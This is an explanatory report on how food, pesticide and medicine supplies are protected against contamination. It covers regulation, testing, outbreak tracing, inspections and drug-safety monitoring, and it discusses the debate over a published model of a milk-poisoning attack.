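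Harmful medicines aren't always withdrawn soon after the harm is discovered. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Those newer drugs were withdrawn a median of ten years after launch. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

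If the hypothetical product above harmed 50 people a day for ten years, it would harm more than 180,000 people, which would be a disaster but still well short of a million. Ten years is probably too pessimistic for a contaminant. Regulators have to weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits, often using only a few case reports. A contaminant has no benefits, and a recall can remove the bad batches while clean ones stay on sale. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded drugs withdrawn because of contamination, so their figures are better evidence of how slowly regulators act on uncertain harm than of how long a known poison would stay on the market.

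Air pollution is the strongest counterexample, because it continues to kill people even though its harm is widely known. Turchin notes that the World Health Organization estimates it causes about 7 million premature deaths a year. Much of it comes from heating, cooking, transport and power stations, which people cannot easily do without. Most foods and medicines are easier to replace, but not all of them are, as the FDA found when it asked Baxter to delay its wider heparin recall. Air pollution has also not caused society to break down, and average life expectancy has continued to rise because improvements elsewhere have outweighed the harm.

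The infertility scenarios on internet forums are an attempt to get around these limits. Turchin agrees that it could take decades to identify a chemical that affects reproduction, and cites a reported 60% fall in the average sperm count since the 1970s, whose cause is unknown. The example is fair, but scientists noticed the fall while most people could still have children. A sudden loss of fertility across a country would show up in its birth figures within about a year, and a gradual one would leave more time to find the cause or develop treatments.

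Turchin estimates the chance of a severe global chemical contamination event in the twenty-first century at less than 0.1%. This estimate includes accidents, natural disasters and deliberate attacks, so it implies an even lower chance that someone would cause such an event by poisoning a product. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it predates today's AI systems. It is also of little use for judging the risk of a smaller event that kills thousands.

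### The dispute over poisoned milk

Quick detection is less useful if people finish a product before the first victims fall ill. This possibility was central to a dispute that began in 2005, when Wein and Liu, in *Analyzing a Bioterror Attack on the Food Supply*, modelled a terrorist poisoning of milk that passed through a single processing plant. They found that the attackers would need a minimum quantity of toxin, because the milk is mixed and diluted before anyone drinks it, but they couldn't say how much because too little is known about how people respond to different doses.

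If the attackers had enough, the milk could poison several hundred thousand people, because it would move quickly through shops and homes, unless the first patients raised the alarm in time. Wein and Liu also found that prompt, specific testing during processing might eliminate the threat for less than one cent a gallon. Their model has so many victims because many people drink the milk within days and a large share of them receive a dangerous dose, but the harm is limited to the customers of one plant. To poison ten million people, attackers would need to contaminate the output of perhaps twenty or more such plants before an alarm about any of them stopped the rest.

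Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish Wein and Liu's paper on 25 May 2005, but delayed it after US health department officials objected that it amounted to a blueprint for terrorists. Wein and Liu replied that much of the information was already easy to find, and Wein argued that publishing weaknesses puts pressure on slow-moving governments and companies to fix them. The journal published the paper about a month late without substantive changes. Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that open analysis of terrorism "can make the nation safer", but the health department still disagreed.

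Other critics were alarmed because they thought the paper made the attack look much easier than it was. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, and George Smith of the research group GlobalSecurity.org wrote a reply to an article by Wein in the New York Times. The newspaper declined to print the reply, but the Federation of American Scientists carries it online. Leitenberg and Smith argued that Wein had little evidence that terrorists could make enough of the toxin. The paper spent little more than a paragraph on this question and relied on three sources, including a short news story whose central claim UN weapons inspectors had been unable to verify.

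Wein also wrote that a terrorist could follow a manual from the internet. Leitenberg and Smith, who had a copy, said that it left out essential information and that no known terrorist group had the skills or equipment to follow even the instructions it did contain. They made an exception for whoever was behind the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Wein also suggested that terrorists might buy the toxin on the black market, but Leitenberg and Smith knew of no such seller.

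By Wein's own account, three of the model's main assumptions were each uncertain by a factor of about a thousand or more: how much toxin terrorists could make, how deadly it would be, and how much of it would survive processing. Leitenberg and Smith multiplied the three factors and concluded that the true result could be a billionth of Wein's estimate, which would mean no victims.

A billionth is the extreme case, because it requires all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount. If the errors were independent, some would usually offset others, and a typical combined error would be closer to a factor of 160,000. The estimate would still be unreliable, because an attack with less than the minimum quantity would do almost nothing, so much smaller errors could make the difference between hundreds of thousands of victims and none. The outcome could also be worse than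 estimated, but the number of people who drink the plant's milk limits how much worse.

Much of the disagreement arose because the researchers were addressing different questions. Wein and Liu mainly asked what would happen if someone had enough toxin, while Leitenberg and Smith asked whether anyone could get it. Both could be right, in which case the attack would be devastating but very unlikely. Past attacks give the critics some support. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) reviewed attacks from 1946 to 2015 and found that access to dangerous agents was key to most of those that went ahead. Attacks during manufacture or before sale had caused comparatively few deaths and illnesses.

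The government and the dairy industry had nevertheless taken the scenario seriously for years. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), David Acheson of the FDA explained that the agency's own assessments had raised concerns about this kind of attack. In the same volume, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association said that the FDA had brought it to the industry's attention in 2002, and that government scientists had studied it as early as the 1950s and judged the threat to milk negligible. He also said that tests on milk contradicted Wein's assumption about how much toxin would survive processing. But the tests weren't public, so outsiders couldn't check them, and the industry had an interest in reassuring its customers.

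The two sides agreed that changes at the processing plant could greatly reduce the danger. Wein had recommended processing milk in a way that would destroy more of the toxin. Leitenberg and Smith replied that, according to an internal document, most of the industry had quietly done so about a year earlier.

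## How are food and pesticides protected?

Five layers protect the food supply: prevention, testing, disease surveillance, tracing and recall. The dairies that changed how they process milk were using prevention. Prevention and testing can keep a contaminant from reaching anyone. The other three mostly work after people have begun to fall ill, so they shorten the time a product goes on doing harm.

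### What food companies must do

Most food safety law deals with accidents. Manufacturers in the United States and Europe have to work out which hazards are likely to arise in their process and control them, for example by cooking food long enough to kill bacteria. American companies must consider adulteration for profit in the same way.

A 2011 US law required the FDA to deal separately with intentional adulteration, which in American food law means contamination meant to cause wide-scale harm to public health. FDA (2016) did this in a rule that most large companies had to follow from 2019. The rule covers American and foreign plants that must register with the agency. According to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule for Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration*, a summary for the public, it applies to 3,400 companies with 9,800 facilities.

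The rule exempts farms, animal feed producers, some makers of alcoholic drinks, and businesses with sales below $10 million a year. The FDA aimed it at large companies because their products reach many people.

Every covered facility must write a food defence plan. For each step in making each type of food, the facility must assess how much harm a contaminant added there could do, how easily a person could get at the product, and whether an attacker would be likely to succeed. It must protect any vulnerable step and explain in writing why the protection is good enough. It must then train the staff involved, check that they follow the plan, and correct any lapses. It must review the plan at least every three years.

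The plan must account for an attacker who works at the plant. The FDA's first draft did not count general security, such as a fence around the site, as a protective measure because it doesn't stop an employee. The final version allows more types of measure, but they must still protect the vulnerable step from an insider. This priority is sensible because most people who have contaminated products on a large scale were already in the industry.

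The FDA describes such attacks as "not likely to occur". It calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost of $280 million to $490 million a year, but didn't estimate how many it would actually prevent. The rule would have to stop 28 to 48 attacks a year if they were all like those the United States has already seen, or one every 270 to 460 years if they were catastrophic, with thousands of deaths.

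These figures imply that the FDA valued the damage from one catastrophic attack at about $130 billion, and that the rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. It is unclear whether the chance was ever that high, since no known attack on food has killed thousands of people. The rule may still be good value as insurance, but its existence isn't evidence that the government expects an attack.

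The European Union has no equivalent rule. Its 2002 general food law makes every food business, from farms to shops, responsible for the safety of what it sells and requires it to record whom it bought from and whom it supplied. National inspectors must also look for fraud, and governments warn one another about dangerous products through a shared alert system. Many European manufacturers have food defence plans anyway, because large retailers insist on private certification that requires them. Attacks are too rare to tell whether the American or the European approach prevents more of them.

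Testing plays a supporting role in protecting food. Food companies rely mainly on controlling how food is made, and they test ingredients, equipment and finished food to confirm that the controls work. Governments also test food in shops and at borders, and can increase testing at short notice when they suspect a particular product.

### From the first patient to the recall

Outbreaks are usually discovered when several patients turn out to have something in common. If the cause is a bacterium, public laboratories read its genome and compare it with others in a national database, which lets them link patients in different states. If the cause is a chemical, detection depends more on doctors and poison centres noticing an unusual cluster of symptoms. Investigators then ask the patients what they ate, look for a food that patients mention more often than healthy people do, and trace it back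 through the supply chain.

For common bacteria such as *Salmonella*, officials generally need three to four weeks after a person falls ill to confirm that the person is part of an outbreak, according to the CDC. Recalls can add to the delay. The US health department's inspector general examined 30 food recalls from 2012 to 2015 and found that they began an average of 57 days after the FDA learned of the hazard. The inspector general did not choose the recalls at random, so the average may not be typical.

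A large accidental outbreak of Cyclospora, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea, shows how the process worked under pressure in the summer of 2026. According to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), the first illness in the final count began on 14 June. By 13 July, officials knew of more than 400 cases in four states.

Food Safety Magazine (2026) reported that nearly 70% of the patients Michigan's health department interviewed had eaten at the same restaurant chain, and that 89.5% of an early group had chosen items containing iceberg lettuce. The FDA used supply records to trace food from the restaurants where patients had eaten back to one processor in Mexico. On 17 July, 33 days after the first illness, the company recalled all its iceberg lettuce from the region.

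Nobody had found the parasite Cyclospora in the lettuce. A sample from the border appeared to contain it the next day, but FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) records that the agency's experts rechecked the result and withdrew it as a false positive. The agency stood by the recall because the evidence from interviews and supply records was strong enough without that result. Inspectors later found the parasite in wastewater at the processing plant and in a ditch at one grower, but Outbreak Database's *2026 Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Infections Associated with Lettuce* says there isn't enough evidence to establish how the lettuce became contaminated.

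The recall worked, but most of the patients were already ill by then. Infections fell from more than 1,000 in a single day at the peak to fewer than two a day on average in August. CDC eventually counted 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states, with at least 570 people in hospital and two deaths. Around the time of the recall, it had linked only 1,644 people to the outbreak, about one in eight of the final total, although the later count also used a broader definition. Near the peak, each extra day the lettuce stayed on sale could have meant another thousand confirmed infections.

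If the lettuce had seriously injured everyone it made ill, this would have been a mass-casualty event. But the delay was largely due to the illness itself. Cyclospora usually takes about a week to cause symptoms, many people recover without seeing a doctor, and a case can take six weeks to reach the CDC. Thousands of people with sudden organ failure would have attracted attention much sooner.

Official counts miss many mild cases for the same reason. Beach (2026), in *FDA declares end to outbreak linked to Trader Joe's chicken wraps*, reported an *E. coli* outbreak with 50 known patients and cited a CDC estimate that 26 cases go undetected for each one confirmed, which would mean about 1,300 more people were ill. The wraps were already off the market when investigators connected them with the outbreak.

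Investigators do not always find the food that caused an outbreak. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) reports that the FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024, with at least 2,592 illnesses and 27 deaths. The FDA did not identify the food in at least 10 of them. Those 10 involved about 300 patients, an average of 30 each, compared with nearly 60 each in the rest. This is to be expected, because a small outbreak gives investigators fewer meals to compare. Large outbreaks, which matter most for a catastrophe, leave the most evidence.

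### Changes in 2025 and 2026

American food companies have traditionally had to record only who supplied them and whom they supplied, so investigators have to go from company to company to trace a food to its origin. In 2022 the FDA issued a rule to speed this up for foods that often cause outbreaks, including some fresh-cut produce, soft cheeses and seafood. Companies would attach a code to each batch, pass it along the supply chain, and give the FDA their records within 24 hours of a request.

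Companies originally had until January 2026 to comply with the FDA's food traceability rule. FDA (2025) announced a 30-month delay, though it said the rule would help remove contaminated food faster and that its requirements would not change. FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) formally proposed the new date, 20 July 2028, because of concerns about how much time businesses would need. Congress then barred the agency from spending money to enforce the rule before that date. Some delay is understandable, since the rule covers more than 323,000 American businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service.

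Marler (2026), in *Publisher's Platform*, is more worried about another instruction from Congress, which tells the FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in how companies track batches. Marler argues that the batch code is the only part of the rule that makes tracing faster, and that missing codes probably caused much of the delay in the lettuce investigation. The funding law that contains these provisions is due to expire on 11 December 2026, so Congress must soon decide whether to renew them. Marler represents many of the lettuce victims and has an interest in stricter rules, but the argument is plausible, and Bhatt's simulation of the food supply is consistent with it.

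The government has also cut back FoodNet, a network through which the CDC and ten state health departments track infections from food. CIDRAP's *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* reported that from July 2025 FoodNet required reports on only two pathogens, both bacteria, down from eight. Reporting on the others, including Cyclospora, became optional. CDC's *About FoodNet* says that the programme was never designed to detect outbreaks and that the systems that do so have not changed. If that is right, the cut mainly makes it harder to tell whether infections are becoming more common over the years, which matters for policy but would make little difference in the first weeks of an emergency.

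Staffing could matter more. In January 2025, GAO reported that the FDA was missing its targets for food inspections, partly because it had too few investigators. Two months later, the health department announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 employees, but said that this would not affect inspectors. According to Food Safety Magazine, a Senate spending bill would order the FDA to lift hiring restrictions on inspectors and scientists.

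In CBS News' *Cyclospora boosts fears that deadlier foodborne outbreaks are ahead*, food safety experts said that cuts to public health had hampered the response to the lettuce outbreak. Consumer Federation of America's *Tracing a Monumental Food Safety Failure* says that the FDA was investigating 19 clusters of illness at once, which officials suggested was a record. The number alone doesn't show that the system has become worse, because more open investigations could mean more contamination, better detection or slower work. But having many investigations open leaves less capacity to respond to a disaster.

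### Pesticides

Pesticides are toxic by design, so governments examine them before anyone can sell them. In the United States, a manufacturer must register each product with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit studies of its effects on people and wildlife. In the European Union, regulators first approve the active substance (the ingredient that kills the pest), and national authorities then authorise each product containing it.

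To register a pesticide, the manufacturer also has to describe how it is made and what impurities the process leaves behind. Regulators limit the impurities that could affect health. The World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization publish specifications that countries with small regulators can use.

An accident in Pakistan in 1976 showed how much impurities in insecticide matter. In the worst month, about 2,800 cases of poisoning occurred among 7,500 workers spraying houses against malaria, and at least five workers died. Some of the insecticide contained unusually high levels of toxic impurities, and the workers had also been careless about getting it on their skin. The epidemic ended when the spraying programme stopped using the most toxic supplies and improved its working practices.

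All of those victims handled the product. People who eat a treated crop are normally exposed to far less of it, because farmers dilute the pesticide before spraying, and sunlight, rain and time break down much of what lands on the plant. Labels also set a minimum wait between spraying and harvest. A contaminant strong enough to kill consumers quickly would therefore probably injure factory workers and farmers first, and their illness would be a warning.

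Regulators set a maximum residue for each pesticide on each crop, usually well below any amount that harmed animals in studies. Official laboratories then test samples of food. In 2022 European countries tested about 110,000 samples, and roughly 96% were within the legal limits. A sample over the limit isn't necessarily dangerous, but it can lead to a fine, a recall or more checks on the supplier.

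Pesticide residues occasionally make people ill. In 1985, more than a thousand people in North America reported symptoms after eating watermelons that some Californian growers had treated with an insecticide not permitted on that crop. The symptoms began within hours, and California stopped watermelon sales within days of the first reports.

Slow harm is harder to control. In 1975 workers at an American factory fell ill from an insecticide they were making, and production there ended. Banana growers in Martinique and Guadeloupe kept using the same insecticide until 1993. It remains in the soil, more than 90% of adults on the islands have traces of it in their blood, and researchers have linked it to prostate cancer. The workers' illness was a warning, but the French authorities took many years to act on it. Although this was an approved product rather than a contaminated one, and the islands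 have fewer than a million inhabitants, the case is still the best reason to doubt that a known danger will always be taken off the market quickly.

Counterfeiters avoid registration by selling unapproved mixtures under false labels. Customs officers and police look for these products at ports and on farms, often with help from manufacturers who can recognise their own packaging. In 2020 a European operation coordinated by the police agency Europol seized more than 1,300 tonnes of illegal pesticides. Counterfeiters have a financial reason to avoid selling products that ruin crops or poison farmers, but they have little reason to check for less obvious dangers.

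### Tracing a chemical to its source

Finding the contaminated product stops the exposure but doesn't identify who was responsible. To find out, investigators can use chemical forensics, which uses a sample's composition to learn where it came from. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, asked an expert group to review the field.

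The OPCW report *Chemical Forensics* (2026) explains that no chemical is completely pure. A sample contains traces of raw materials, solvents and by-products, and may pick up other impurities in storage. Chemists can also measure the proportions of its isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses), which can vary with the origin of the raw materials. The impurities and isotope proportions make up the sample's chemical profile. Two samples with very similar profiles may come from the same batch or from makers who used the same method.

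Police have long used such profiles to link seized cocaine and heroin to the places where they were made. Other laboratories use the profiles to recognise counterfeit medicines and check the origin of olive oil. OPCW investigators in Syria compared samples from chemical attacks to see whether they had the same source.

A profile is most informative when investigators have something to compare it with. Chemical weapons attacks are rare and governments are reluctant to share sensitive data, so the OPCW group recommended building a shared forensic database. It also stressed that these comparisons usually produce a degree of confidence rather than a definite answer. Comparison might be easier for a contaminated food, because investigators could use clean batches and ingredients from each supplier.

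Even when two samples match perfectly, investigators need records, witnesses or a confession to link them to a person. Their legal powers may also be limited. OPCW (2026) notes that its investigation team for Syria can establish facts but cannot assign individual criminal responsibility. In the heparin case, scientists identified the adulterant, but the FDA could not pursue the culprits in China.

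Forensics is therefore most likely to deter people who have something to lose and expect a serious investigation, such as a government that fears retaliation or an employee who realises that only a few people had access to the product. It will do much less to deter someone willing to be caught or to die, or a fraudster who believes that nobody will fall ill and so nobody will investigate. It cannot deter accidents, but it can limit the damage from them, because a chemical match may show which other products contain the same bad ingredient.

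## How are medicines protected?

Medicines have the same five layers of protection as food, but they depend far more on testing. Drug companies test every batch, and the FDA lets them sell only batches that pass. Patients usually can't catch a mistake by looking at a tablet or smelling it.

### From raw material to finished batch

A medicine combines an active ingredient, which treats the illness, with other ingredients that turn it into a tablet, syrup or injection. These ingredients often come from several companies in different countries. According to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, in 2025 India and China had about 36% of the sites that made active ingredients for US-based companies' approved medicines, up from 30% in 2020.

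To keep out unreliable suppliers, a manufacturer should qualify each one before buying from it, by checking who the supplier is, how it works and whether its early deliveries are good. Deliveries usually come with a certificate on which the supplier reports its own test results, but this offers little assurance if the supplier is dishonest or was itself deceived. After the recent syrup poisonings, the FDA advised companies to do their own tests on every container of high-risk ingredients. An identity test checks that the container holds what the label says, and a purity test measures what else is in it.

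The factory must then follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on buildings, equipment, staff, records and laboratories. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains why testing the finished product isn't enough. Testing usually destroys the tablets, so a company might test 100 from a batch of 2 million. That can reveal a problem throughout the batch but may miss one that affects only a few tablets, so the rules require companies to control every step of production. Records of which ingredients went into each batch also make recalls faster and narrower.

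American law calls any medicine from a factory that breaks these rules "adulterated", even if there is nothing wrong with the medicine, so the word doesn't mean that anyone tampered with it. This broad definition lets the FDA go to court before anyone has been hurt. The agency says it cannot force a company to recall a drug, but it can warn the public and seize the product. Companies usually agree to a recall.

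Someone then has to approve the batch for sale. FDA's *21 CFR Part 211 (cGMP)*, the main American rule, gives this job to a quality control unit that can reject any ingredient, package or finished product. In the European Union, a named expert called the Qualified Person certifies each batch. ECA Academy's *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that this person can delegate tasks and rely on the company's quality systems, but needs continuing assurance that this reliance is justified. Both arrangements give someone the authority to stop a batch that the company wants to sell, and make it harder for one dishonest employee to act alone. But whoever approves the batch knows only what the records and tests show, which is why approval did not stop the contaminated heparin.

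Regulators can also refuse a medicine because of concerns about the factory that makes it. In 2024 and 2025 the FDA received nearly 10,000 applications, including requests to change existing medicines, that required it to assess a manufacturing site. By May 2026 it had turned down about 12% of them, at least temporarily, because of concerns about a site. More than half of those refusals involved a site that the agency already knew had serious problems.

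### Known and unknown impurities

A laboratory that tests for a known impurity can choose a method that suits that substance, set a limit and get a clear answer, often from a tiny trace. But the test may not detect any other substance.

Chemists search for an unknown impurity by comparing a sample with clean ones and looking for any difference. They may find one without knowing what caused it, and then have to work out whether it is dangerous or a harmless variation between suppliers. This is slower and usually less sensitive than testing for a known impurity, and it raises more false alarms.

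Regulators added specific tests for the heparin adulterant and the nitrosamines only after they learned of each problem. Those tests are valuable because fraud and accidents often recur, but they protect companies best against contaminants that have already caused trouble.

Several tests protect medicines better if they work on different principles. Suppose one test misses 10% of contaminated batches. If a second test also misses 10%, but for unrelated reasons, both tests will miss only 1% of the batches. If the second test relies on the same property of the medicine as the first, it will tend to miss the same batches, and the share that both miss could stay close to 10%. Running one test twice has the same problem, because repetition can correct a careless measurement but can't reveal contamination that the test is unable to detect.

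More tests also produce more false alarms. Suppose 1 batch in 10,000 is contaminated and each of the two tests wrongly rejects 1% of good batches. Among 10,000 batches, the tests would probably catch the bad one, but they would also reject about 200 good ones. Someone would have to investigate every rejected batch, and patients might go without the medicine in the meantime. It therefore makes sense to concentrate extra testing on the riskiest products and ingredients.

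Americans disagree about whether the government should do more of this testing itself. *How the FDA Relies on Trust Over Testing for 90% of Prescriptions* (2026) criticises the agency for not routinely testing generic medicines, the cheaper copies that make up about 90% of American prescriptions, and for largely dismissing warnings from independent laboratories. AAM (2026), which represents the makers of generics, blames calls for broad testing on misunderstandings about the quality of these medicines. FDA's *10 Things to Know about CDER’s Pharmaceutical Quality Functions* says the agency uses risk to choose which of about 150,000 products to sample, and that decades of testing have shown the vast majority of legally sold drugs meet its standards.

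The FDA's claim is probably right, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In 2025 the agency used a new method to test more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products from 120 sites for the toxic syrup solvents, and none exceeded the safety limit. Even if those products were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 2%. Surveys like this can show that a problem isn't widespread, but they are unlikely to find a single bad batch. Independent testing would still help by checking companies' self-reported results.

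### What inspectors can find

Inspectors visit factories to check whether companies follow the rules. In the year to September 2025, the FDA carried out 1,248 quality inspections of sites that make human medicines, 702 in the United States and 546 abroad. It carried out 972 the year before. The agency lists 5,953 such sites, although 1,704 of them make medical gases. It visits riskier sites more often.

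Inspections have probably still not returned to their level before COVID-19. RAPS's *GAO finds persistent challenges* reported that the FDA made 36% fewer inspections in 2023 than in 2019 and attributed the drop to a shortage of investigators. Vacant posts rose from 25 in November 2021 to 73 in 2023. The FDA saves some effort by relying on trusted foreign regulators. Its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* says the FDA recognised 392 of their routine inspections in 2025, all at sites in the European Union and Britain that make human or animal medicines.

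For years, the FDA inspected American factories without warning but often gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice. A GAO official quoted in CIDRAP's *New report highlights weak FDA oversight* said this may have given companies time to fix problems before inspectors arrived. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more surprise visits abroad. FDA (2026) reported that unannounced inspections had risen from 47% to 87% of the total at its India office and from 19% to 61% at its China office.

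It is hard to tell whether foreign factories are worse. When the FDA announced the change, it said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Food and Medical Facilities*. But in the agency's 2025 figures for medicine factories, 21.6% of inspections in the United States had the worst of three possible outcomes, compared with 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China.

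The first claim covered food and other products as well as medicines, which may explain part of the difference. Advance notice could also have made some foreign factories look better than they were. In addition, about 9.5% of the FDA's inspections of American drug and medical device factories in 2025 followed a complaint or other suspicion, compared with about 3% in China. An inspector who already suspects a problem is more likely to find one. The low Chinese figure is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories are safer.

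The FDA has also proposed a rule that would help it identify more of the foreign factories and suppliers behind imported medicines (Hagstrom and Mizell, 2026, *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories, strengthen domestic production*). In autumn 2026, the agency warned two Chinese ingredient makers that had refused its requests for records and a third that had not properly overseen its raw materials, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

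Inspections are much better at finding careless factories than at catching a saboteur in the act. They still make sabotage harder, because tampering is more likely to be noticed in a factory with good records and controls. They also reduce the accidents and fraud that have done most of the harm so far.

### Following the package

Once a medicine leaves the factory, the main new danger is that someone will swap it for a fake. Serialisation protects against this by giving every package its own code. According to Freyr's *DSCSA Final Compliance Deadline for Small Dispensers*, the American code contains a product number, a serial number, the batch number and the expiry date. A pharmacy that doubts a package can check its code with the manufacturer, and a recall can target particular batches.

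Under the American law, manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must exchange this information electronically. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains that the requirements took effect in November 2023, but the FDA gave companies more time because many found the change difficult and expensive. Small pharmacies have had the most trouble. In August 2026 the agency extended their exemption by a year, and FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the new end date as 27 November 2027. The exemption covers companies with no more than 25 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians.

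The delay matters less for contamination than it may seem, because a code can show that a package is genuine but not that the medicine inside is clean. The contaminated heparin came from the real manufacturer, so every vial would have had a valid code. Serialisation would have helped after the alarm was raised, by showing which hospitals had received which batches.

### How monitoring finds a harmful medicine

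Companies test new medicines on volunteers before selling them, but these trials are little help against a contaminant that enters the product years later. They can also miss the medicine's own rarer side effects. The FDA says normal testing before sale won't identify a reaction that affects fewer than 1 person in 10,000. For example, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including anyone who has a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 people.

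Regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and companies for as long as a medicine is on sale. Companies must tell the FDA about a significant quality problem with most approved drugs within three working days. The agency received 4,059 initial reports of this kind in 2025, and 13% concerned contamination or sterility. It also received 12,276 voluntary reports about quality.

A signal is a pattern of reports that suggests a medicine may be causing a particular reaction. Regulators can't tell from the reports how common the reaction is, because many cases go unreported and the number of people who took the medicine may be unknown. They often compare proportions instead. If 5% of the reports about one medicine mention sudden deafness, compared with 0.5% of the reports about all other medicines, the difference is worth investigating. Investigators then check whether the reaction began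 soon after a dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine, and whether the patients had received the same batch.

Some harms stand out much sooner than others. Suppose, for example, that a million people take a medicine, and that a rare and distinctive reaction normally affects one person in a million each year. Among the users, there would normally be an average of 0.25 cases every three months. Three or more cases would occur by chance in only about one in 460 such periods, and five or more in about one in 150,000.

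Three cases might still be a coincidence, because regulators watch many medicines for many reactions. If they watched 10,000 combinations like this one, about 22 would have three or more cases by chance every three months. Only about once every four years would a combination have five or more cases by chance. In this example, five cases among a million users are therefore a strong signal, if doctors recognise and report them.

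Suppose instead that a contaminant raises the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, and that 1% of users would normally have one each year. In a group of 10,000 users, the expected number of heart attacks a year would rise from 100 to 110. But the number commonly varies by about 10 from year to year anyway, so nobody could tell the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a study would need to spend a year following about 163,000 users and the same number of similar people who don't take the medicine.

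Among the million users, the contaminant would cause 1,000 extra heart attacks a year, compared with five cases of the distinctive reaction, but individual doctors would have little reason to suspect the medicine. Even a very large study might not show whether the medicine was responsible, because people who take a medicine are often less healthy than people who don't, and that alone could explain a 10% difference in heart attacks.

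Defenders should encourage doctors to report strange reactions quickly, but they shouldn't rely on those reports to find a small rise in a common illness. They need large collections of health records that show which batch each patient received. Patients who receive different batches of the same medicine tend to be similar, so comparing them avoids much of the bias in comparing users with non-users.

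Batch numbers can also reveal harm that is hard to see in the overall figures. Suppose that one contaminated batch went to 50,000 of the million users and raised their risk of a heart attack by 30%. Heart attacks in that group would rise from 500 to 650, an increase far larger than the usual variation of about 22. Among all users they would rise from 10,000 to 10,150, an increase not much larger than the usual variation of 100. Investigators can't compare batches this way when reports leave out the batch number, as most reports of heparin deaths did.

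Contamination that caused a global catastrophe would be easier to detect statistically. A billion people would have to take the medicine for a 10% rise in heart attacks to cause a million extra cases a year. With that many users, the rise could be distinguished from chance variation, although someone would still have to look for it and rule out other explanations. Subtle contamination could plausibly harm thousands of people before anyone noticed, but harm on a much larger scale would leave far more evidence, and investigators in many countries could look for it independently.

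### Where regulation is weaker

All these protections depend on well-funded regulators, which many countries lack. WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) estimates that at least 1 in 10 medicines in low- and middle-income countries is either substandard, meaning it fails to meet quality standards, or falsified, meaning someone deliberately misrepresented what it is or where it came from.

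The estimate comes from a 2017 review of about 100 earlier studies in 88 countries. The Center for Biosimilars' *1 in 10 Drugs Is Falsified or Substandard* reports that 10.5% of 11,156 samples from low-income countries failed, as did 10.6% of 36,884 samples from middle-income countries. These samples are large enough that the margin of error is well under one percentage point. But that margin accounts only for chance, and the original researchers may have been more likely to sample medicines or shops they already suspected. The review also included only public studies in English.

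The problem may be worse in Africa. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Delays Falsified Medicine Mechanism Reform Amid Health Crisis* cites an estimate of 18.7% for the continent. Rich countries have no equally broad figure, but the gap between this estimate and the FDA's findings is too large to be explained by sampling differences alone. In one large American survey of medicines that are hard to make, every sample contained a consistent dose and dissolved properly, wherever it came from. Those tests wouldn't necessarily detect an unknown contaminant, but they would catch many of the medicines that fail in poorer countries.

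Most of the estimated deaths come from medicines that don't work rather than poisonous ones. Daily Trust's *1 in 10 drugs in Africa fake, says WHO report* describes two models published alongside the 2017 review. One estimated that bad antibiotics might kill 72,000 to 169,000 children with pneumonia each year, and the other that bad malaria medicines might cause 116,000 extra deaths. A 2023 UN report put the malaria figure at 267,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. These estimates are very uncertain, but even the lowest is far above the known death toll from any contaminated medicine. The deaths are hard to notice because a child who dies after receiving a useless antibiotic seems to have died of pneumonia.

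The World Health Organization has run a global reporting system since 2013, through which national regulators share information about suspect products. The system depends on countries to report cases. Infection Control Today reported that just 2% of the reports in the early years came from the WHO's South-East Asia region, which then had about a quarter of the world's population. That probably means most cases there went unreported.

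When a dangerous product may have reached several countries, the WHO issues a public alert. Recent alerts cover both fakes and genuine products with faults. In December 2025, WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°7/2025* (2025) warned of a fake breast cancer medicine in five countries in Africa and the Middle East. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°2/2026* (2026) warned of a fake version of another cancer medicine, found in Iran, Russia and Türkiye, where sellers offered it online and at least one pharmacy supplied it to patients. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°3/2026* (2026) covered a fake version of a third cancer medicine.

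Strict regulation doesn't prevent every fault either. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°1/2026* (2026) concerned metallic particles in injections that a company in Ireland had made for medical scans. Affected batches from this one factory had reached all the WHO's regions. Ireland's regulator told the WHO about the fault in March, and the alert came out on 7 May. The WHO can act faster in an emergency. TravelHealthPro dates the WHO's alert about the contaminated Indian syrups to 13 October 2025, five days after India's regulator had notified it, but children had died by then.

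## How much could AI help a person who wanted to do this?

A person who wanted to harm many people by contaminating a product would face four obstacles. They would need the knowledge and practical skill to do it, materials and equipment, and access to a product that many people use. They would also have to avoid detection by checks on the product and by the doctors and investigators who respond when people fall ill.

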